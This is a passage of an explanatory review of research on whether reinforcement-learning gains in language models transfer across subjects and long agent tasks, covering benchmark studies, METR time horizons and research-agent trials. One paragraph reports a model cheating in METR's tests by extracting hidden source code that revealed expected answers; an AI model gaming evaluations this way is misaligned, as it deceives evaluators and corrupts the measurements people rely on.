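One study compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects each model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. Two sizes of one coding model gained 30 and 25 points on code, but outside code the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24. Some starting models scored close to zero on easy tasks. One solved 0.5% of a set of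 simple programming problems before training and 76.8% afterwards, so part of its gain probably came from learning to answer in a usable form.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which is easier to interpret. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason by imitating R1, and trained three copies of it on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code and one on a mixture of other subjects.

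Training on mathematics improved the model's coding. Its score rose from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 47.4% to 51.4% on the simple programming problems. In the unstructured subjects, its score on legal questions barely changed (58.6% to 58.5%), but its score on financial questions fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. In medicine, it gained two points on questions about research papers and lost nearly three points on exam questions.

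Training on code did less for mathematics, and it helped with only some programming tasks. The score on one coding benchmark rose from 11.2% to 25.3%, while the score on another, HumanEval, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Tasks grouped under a broad label such as "code" can therefore respond to the same training in opposite ways.

Surprisingly, the copy trained on other subjects improved slightly on all four mathematics tests, by between half a point and about four points, but got worse overall on the unstructured tests. Its score on financial questions fell by more than ten points. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on unstructured reasoning also helps with mathematics because it contains the elements of structured reasoning. They also think that unstructured subjects have too little in common for training on one to help with another.

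The evidence that training on unstructured subjects improves mathematics is weak. Among the 18 existing models, Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 21 points in mathematics from such training, but both finance models scored lower on three of the four mathematics tests. Much of the average gain seems to come from one model, listed as trained on following instructions, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on the AIME contest. In the controlled experiment, almost any further practice at answering questions could have produced the small gains in mathematics.

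Hu and colleagues also checked whether mathematics and code call for similar reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks, then used GPT-4o to label each step by type, such as planning, calculating or checking. They measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, with 0 meaning identical mixes. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the unstructured subjects, and 0.69 between code and the unstructured subjects. This supports grouping mathematics with code, but it describes how only one model solves problems, and similar steps may still require very different knowledge.

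### How far the two results conflict

Both papers report that practising mathematics by reinforcement learning can improve programming. Much of their apparent disagreement about everything else comes from their choice of tests, which mostly differed. Following an instruction or answering questions about a short passage takes little specialist knowledge, whereas a question about a company's finances may take a lot. Huan and colleagues' closest test to the unstructured subjects was the medical exam, where reinforcement learning raised scores by only 2.6 points.

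The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation explains less, because the two controlled experiments used very similar reinforcement learning but began at different stages. Huan and colleagues' model had not yet learned to write long reasoning, so learning to do so could improve it in many subjects. The model in the other experiment had already learned this from R1, so any general benefit or damage from learning to reason may have occurred before the experiment began.

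One of Hu and colleagues' variations supports this explanation. When they repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta that hadn't imitated R1, scores outside mathematics rose by an average of 1.4 points instead of falling by 1.8. Llama's score on the medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. A jump that large after training only on mathematics probably came partly from the model giving its answers in the required form more often. The practised subject's advantage over the others was about five points in both cases, so Hu and colleagues treat Llama as confirming their result. But the two models' results differ on whether other subjects improve at all.

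*Breaking Barriers* concludes in its conference abstract that gains generalise "inconsistently" and can vanish in subjects with different patterns of reasoning, which is a fair description of both experiments.

### Six subjects, trained separately and together

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that mathematics practice helped less with logic puzzles than with science questions. If structure were what mattered, logic puzzles should have benefited at least as much. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. For each subject, they trained separate copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems.

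The model improved in mathematics, code and science after practising other subjects, but it improved meaningfully in logic, simulation and tables only when it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring that knowledge out, whereas it had to learn the less familiar subjects from scratch. They didn't measure how often each subject occurred in the pretraining text. Difficulty could also be part of the reason, since even within mathematics and code, practice in other subjects helped much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

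Comparisons with other groups' models show the same split. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 32 billion weights trained mainly on mathematics, scored 55.7% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Cheng and colleagues' Guru model of the same size scored 50.6%, although its training included science. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and Guru scored 45.2%. So training on mathematics can be enough for a model to do well on science exam questions while barely helping it with these puzzles, even though the puzzles look closer to mathematics.

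The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning teaches one general habit of longer, more careful thought. When the model was trained on a single subject, its answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tables. Shorter answers can still be careful, but a single habit doesn't easily explain changes in opposite directions.

Training on harder problems didn't produce broader gains either. The smaller model scored 21.7% on AIME after training on mostly difficult mathematics problems, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range. But its HumanEval score was lower, at 73.1% compared with 82.3%. The harder selection raised its score on one of the two table tests and lowered it on the other.

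Training on all six subjects together worked about as well as training on each one alone, and sometimes better. This supports the view that developers can broaden a model's abilities by adding subjects, because doing so did little harm to the ones already covered. Whether variety also helps with new subjects is less clear. Cheng and colleagues tested their Guru models, which were trained on all six subjects, on two benchmarks outside those subjects, IFEval and LiveBench. The smaller model did no better than rivals with narrower training. The larger one scored 34.3% on LiveBench, over five points more than its rivals, but LiveBench includes mathematics and coding, so part of that lead may not be transfer.

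### Better mathematics from practising conversation

An experiment on transfer from mathematics also needs a comparison with a model that practised something different for the same amount of time. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Where and What to Reward?*, varying the practice material and the source of the reward separately. They used 5,000 prompts each time and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Some copies were rewarded for a correct final answer, and others were rewarded by a preference model, which has been trained on what people like and is not given the correct answer. Scores are again percentages, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to open-ended requests.

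| Practice material | Source of reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Contest mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Contest mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests | Preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on chat requests improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics had a small advantage only on the hardest mathematics, scoring 14.3% on recent AIME contests compared with 11.7% for chat requests. Open-ended conversation improved substantially with an answer checker, but more than twice as much with a preference model and chat requests. A larger model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, and a second judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in the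 same order.

Yin and colleagues found that training on conversation improved code nearly as much as training on mathematics did, so when a model in another experiment gets better at code after practising mathematics, that doesn't establish that mathematical reasoning has carried over. Both gains may occur because any reasonable reinforcement learning makes a pretrained model use what it already knows more effectively. Most of the gain in mathematics and code also came within about the first 1,000 chat requests and 15 updates, which seems too little for a model to learn much that is new.

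Another possible explanation is that chat requests cover many subjects, so a good preference model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning and could reward some of the same things as an answer checker. Better formatting alone doesn't explain the improvement, at least in mathematics. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Correct answers with bad formatting made up only 1.8% to begin with.

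Results on science questions, which matter most for this dispute, are the least stable. Practising mathematics with an answer checker left the score on GPQA Diamond unchanged, and practising with checked questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, lowered it to 38.9%. Practising with the preference model raised it to 49.0%, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so that gain amounts to 11 more correct answers. All these kinds of practice raised the larger model's score, by about three to seven points.

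### New ability or better odds

The early gains in that experiment raise the question of whether reinforcement learning adds ability at all, or only makes a model succeed more often at things it could already do. Researchers investigate this by giving the model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

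pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

In an invented test, half the problems are routine and half are unusual. Before training, a base model solves each routine problem on 20% of attempts and each unusual one on 3%. After training, the rates are 80% and 0.1%. Training has made the usual approach much more reliable but has nearly eliminated the odd approaches that the unusual problems need.

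| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% |

On a single attempt, the trained model is more than three times as likely to solve a problem. With 100 attempts, the base model solves nearly all the problems, because even a 3% chance of solving an unusual problem on each attempt gives it about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once. The trained model still fails on most of the unusual problems.

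Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

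A base model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of its rare successes. Among 25 of the hardest school arithmetic problems it solved, 24 had at least one sound derivation. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which is consistent with it being able to write them itself, but Yue and colleagues tested this on only two problems. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. They concluded that current RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't take it beyond what its base model can do.

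A model trained to imitate R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that imitation can teach a model kinds of mathematical reasoning it didn't have. It can also damage the model's other skills in the way Huan and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning adds less because it mostly reinforces what the model could already write, and this may also be why it does less damage to other skills.

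Other results suggest that the limit isn't universal. On AIME problems, Cheng and colleagues found that the base model with 7 billion weights overtook its trained version after 64 attempts, but the one with 32 billion never did. On zebra puzzles, the trained models of both sizes could solve problems that their base models couldn't. They also found that training makes a model's attempts more alike, and that sampling settings that encourage variety recover some of the lost range. Yue and colleagues had adjusted for this too, but the adjustment closed only part of the gap in their tests. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 32, but Cheng and colleagues' curves crossed only at 64, so Yin and colleagues' base models might still have caught up with more attempts.

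In 2025, Liu and colleagues used prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to challenge the idea of a fixed limit. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu's team found that long training can discover strategies that the base model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling, especially in subjects where it starts out weak. This fits the zebra puzzle results. The models Yue and colleagues tested had been trained with reinforcement learning mostly on mathematics and code, where pretraining leaves the least to discover. Given the ProRL and zebra puzzle results, the claim that reinforcement learning never adds ability is too strong, although it may be roughly right for short training in familiar subjects.

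*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, or planned order of practice, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Order could plausibly matter because a model that first masters easier versions of a problem may begin to solve the hard one occasionally, and RLVR needs those occasional successes to work. A series of such steps could make a model dependable at something its base model almost never does.

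In practice, better odds of success can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. It could already do every step, but it can now do a task that was practically out of reach. This is a good argument that the gains are general, as long as the model also becomes more reliable in subjects it didn't practise.

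A high pass@100 is also useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but a biologist with 100 explanations for a failed experiment can't test them all. For most scientific work, the chance that the first answer is right matters more, and that is what reinforcement learning improves most reliably.

### From small open models to frontier systems

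All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly little training. Yin and colleagues' main runs each used about 61,000 attempts, compared with more than five million for R1-Zero. It isn't clear how the results would change with scale. Cheng and colleagues found that the larger model gained more range from reinforcement learning, while Hu and colleagues found that size didn't make gains spread more widely. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training, better exploration or multi-step practice with tools might overcome the limit they found.

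Nearly all the controlled experiments also used Qwen models or models derived from them, and Qwen responds unusually well to reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues describe work in which Qwen's performance rose substantially even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other model families showed a much weaker effect. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore be specific to Qwen. The one Llama experiment described above gave a noticeably different result outside mathematics.

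Leading developers train on many subjects and often combine reinforcement learning with imitation, so the damage seen after training on mathematics alone may not appear in their products. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on those products because the training data are secret. They also can't compare pass@k before and after training unless the developer releases the earlier version of the model.

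The small experiments are most informative about cause and effect. Anyone who claims that practice on checkable problems always improves other reasoning, or never does, has to explain their results. The experiments are less informative about scientific reasoning, because even the science and medical questions came with stored answers. None of the models had to decide which experiment to run or work out why one had failed.

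## Whether coding agents' gains reach other long tasks

In the training experiments, models mostly answered self-contained questions. An agent may have to take hundreds of connected steps, and one early mistake can ruin the rest. Coding agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025. They should also be getting better at office work and research if they have mainly learned to keep a long task on course, but other work should benefit much less if they have mainly learned to write software.

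### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts the same tasks, six times each in the current version, and METR fits a curve to its results:

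probability of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses in its index. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that β averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. With that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

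A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand the agent two hours of work, or that the agent works for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so two hours of their work is closer to two hours from a new employee than from someone who knows the project.

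### From one hour to more than sixteen

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least four times in little over a year, whereas it had doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

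METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the collection, the point at which it would start to fail has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original collection had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. The collection has since grown to 228 tasks. A statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), finds that how long a task takes people is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, although the relationship is irregular between two and 30 minutes.

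Cheating has made the measurements even harder. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

The rise is far larger than the likely errors, but the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord notes that a program could score all of them, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

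### Computer use, office work and research

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmark scores. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and software were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

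These estimates were rough. For OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume a value for β. OSWorld's developers also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so those failures are weak evidence about an agent's ability to plan. The similar growth rates are consistent with both the deep and the contingent explanations.

Desktop tasks have since become much longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) contains 108 professional workflows, often involving several programs, that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. It reports binary accuracy, which is the share of workflows the agent completes in full, and partial accuracy, which gives credit for the parts it gets right. If every workflow had ten equally weighted requirements and an agent always met eight, its partial accuracy would be 80% and its binary accuracy zero. Binary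 accuracy is more useful to an employer who doesn't want to check the work, but partial accuracy shows progress that the binary score misses.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents fail these workflows partly because they lose track of a constraint or information they found earlier, or don't check the result. Software projects can go wrong in the same ways, so practice with code could help agents with these workflows too.

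Coding skill can also help more directly, by letting an agent turn part of an office task into a programming task. The main published agents for OSWorld 2.0 typically only click and type, but *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent can also run commands and scripts on the same machine. This would help in an office, where most of the material is already in files, but much less with work that has no digital form, such as preparing a tissue sample.

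Models have also improved at everyday tasks, a weakness of reasoning models in 2025. On OpenAI's own benchmark of tasks such as shopping and budgeting, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, scored 80%, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Users wrote the scoring criteria, so the tasks can have more than one right answer. But OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the gain came from training on similar tasks, so we can't tell how much carried over from other training.

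Professional work is still very hard for agents. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including biology, chip design, law and software, and the best model scored 12%. According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, all the models scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, where the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

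The law tasks may be harder than the software ones, so the zeros don't necessarily show that the gains are narrow. Nobody can compare the two sets as METR does without knowing how long humans take on both. Start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they benefit if models appear to need more of it. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity.

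Companies' internal records avoid some of the problems of benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. He says the length of task that agents can complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Much of this work is computing research, so differences in subject can't fully explain the gap. Messy instructions and unclear goals seem to contribute too.

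### Office practice and software repairs

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether training on one kind of long task helps with another. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and file systems. None was a software engineering task. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

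The untrained model completed so few of the tasks that there was little to reward during reinforcement learning. Mehta and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. During reinforcement learning, a program checked the final files and rewarded each attempt mainly for the share of requirements it met. The researchers then tested the model on 40 held-back office tasks and five outside benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

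| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back tasks | Office work like the training tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated user | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in existing software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work at a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

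The gains were largest on the held-back tasks and on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and shared some of their tools. The more surprising gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 problems.

The model also worked differently after training. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, found that the share of software attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines added fell from 416 to 112. The model reread less of what it had already seen.

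Ritchie and colleagues found similar changes in office work. One task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. The original model divided clicks by visits and continued even after noting that the resulting rates, which were above 100%, were strange. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a software task, the original model wrote correct code, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, whereas the trained model recognised that the test was outdated. In both cases, the trained model kept track of the task's purpose while working on a detail. Ritchie and colleagues chose these examples from tasks that only the trained model passed, so they don't show how common the improvements were.

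This is some of the best direct evidence that a way of working can carry over between long tasks, but the experiment has several weaknesses. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model, once, and they claim no statistical significance. The training tasks included command-line work, which is also part of software engineering. The model may have picked up its habit of testing by imitating Kimi, so nobody knows how much reinforcement learning contributed. Mehta and colleagues also didn't compare the model with one trained for as long on something else. That matters because, in Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

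All the researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies training data and environments to AI developers. In its account of the work, Surge AI describes the training tasks as one of its collections, so the company gains if customers believe that the skills transfer. But the researchers kept the outside benchmarks out of training, and they list most of these weaknesses themselves.

The experiment also tests transfer only from office work to code. Most developers have gone in the other direction, and transfer may not be equally strong both ways. Training a copy of the same model on software alone, then testing it on the office tasks, would show more directly whether coding agents' gains carry over.

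Performance stopped improving during a second round of training on the same 363 tasks and was worse by the third. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of tasks would help more, which fits the view that developers can broaden agents' abilities by investing in more varied training.

### Two research questions without an answer key

A program could score the result of every task in Mehta and colleagues' experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that only an expert could judge. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

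One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only for harmful changes, without knowing the correct answers for the new data.

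Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days through the OpenClaw harness, with $3,000 of model use, separate funds for specialised processors, and full internet access. People stepped in three times: to fix a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

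The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble started when those ideas didn't work. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data.
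- They responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without redesigning the research.
- They rarely abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They managed time and money badly, and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent.
- They lost track of explicit instructions, such as the page limit.

In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the paper, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model could score well by learning the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way.

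The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage in detecting harmful changes. The grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he objected to drawing a general claim from a few failures, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

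Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent used better data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two projects are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but the papers were so far below the standard for acceptance that mild bias in the grading probably doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. They released the reviews and many of the records so that others can check their interpretation. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have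 encouraged the weak negative result.

### Carrying out a task and deciding what would answer it

The same group had previously asked a similar agent to build and release an iPhone app, which it did by itself. An app that crashes clearly needs fixing, but when a research experiment finds nothing, someone has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the experiment was too weak to confirm it.

Suppose an idea is correct, but a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. A researcher who runs the experiment once and drops the idea if the result is negative has a 70% chance of dropping a correct idea. The code may run correctly and the report may be honest, as the agents' reports largely were. The mistake is treating one small experiment as enough evidence, and testing the code can't catch that.

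METR has begun to test this kind of judgement, and published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what would count as evidence of an ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their results on checkable tasks kept improving.

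Poor judgement explains only part of what went wrong in Kirgis and colleagues' projects. Both agents exceeded a clear page limit, and they could check their remaining time and money at any time. These are failures to carry out a specified task over several days, and better memory or a better harness might fix them. Ritchie and colleagues' results suggest that training can also help a model retain its goals.

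Judgement may also become trainable, because a reliable AI reviewer could provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers available to the agents raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

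Agents can speed up research before they can direct it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses a partly redacted METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is compatible with the two rejected papers, because agents can speed up a project by doing much of the work quickly, even if people still choose every question and judge every result.

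## Logic and abstraction on unfamiliar problems

When an agent fails at a research project, it is hard to tell whether the cause was its logic, knowledge, planning or judgement. Short puzzles isolate logic better, and researchers use two kinds. One kind changes a detail of a familiar problem to test whether a model works through the new version or repeats the usual answer. The other kind is newly invented, with rules that nobody has published. In 2026 leading models still made elementary mistakes on altered problems, but GPT-6 Astra could work out unpublished games in fewer moves than a typical human player.

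### Extra kiwis and taller towers

The problem about Oliver's kiwis, in which an irrelevant remark about five small ones misled models, comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by Apple researchers. A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

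Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could solve small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

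A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), blamed the failures on the requirement to list every move. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 wrote one with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The objection holds for 13 or more disks, because the models could write at most 64,000 tokens and the full list, at ten tokens a move, would exceed that. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that accuracy fell sharply after about eight disks, when the list would still fit easily. Programs for this puzzle also appear in many textbooks, so a model could write one from memory.

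Occasional wrong moves may explain more of the failure. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Its success rate would collapse as disks were added, even though its ability to work out each move had not changed.

River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, had a plainer flaw. Actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a score of zero on those versions doesn't measure reasoning.

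### Fifty metres to the car wash

Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones can fail on much simpler questions. In February 2026 someone asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

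Li and colleagues studied what determines the answer in seven open models. They scored each model by taking the log probability it gave to "walk" and subtracting the log probability it gave to "drive", so a positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model had worked out that the car must be at the car wash, it would favour driving at every distance, and the distance would hardly affect its score. None of the seven behaved like this. Each model's score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as its score for the coffee shop, but was lower by a roughly constant amount:

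score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop − constant.

At 100 metres, six models favoured walking for all six wordings of the question. They switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and three kilometres. The need for the car therefore worked as one consideration against walking, and a short distance could outweigh it.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because it favoured walking only weakly to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop ten metres away was 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Subtracting its constant of 2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

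Li and colleagues also changed parts of the question, and found that contradicting the distance shifted the models' answers 8.7 to 38 times as much as contradicting the goal. They treat this ratio as a rough indication, because it was only 1.2 to 19 when they used neutral replacements.

In these measurements, the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Other experiments suggest that a model can often do better if it writes down the aim first. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 always failed with a bare prompt, but succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts when it had to state the situation and the task before answering. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there.

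A follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instructions worked 100 times out of 100 on their own. When they were placed inside a long prompt from a real product, they worked in none of 20 attempts with one version of the prompt and six of 20 with another. The model had the knowledge it needed, but whether it used that knowledge depended on the surrounding text. Agents usually work under long prompts like these.

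### When walking is the right answer

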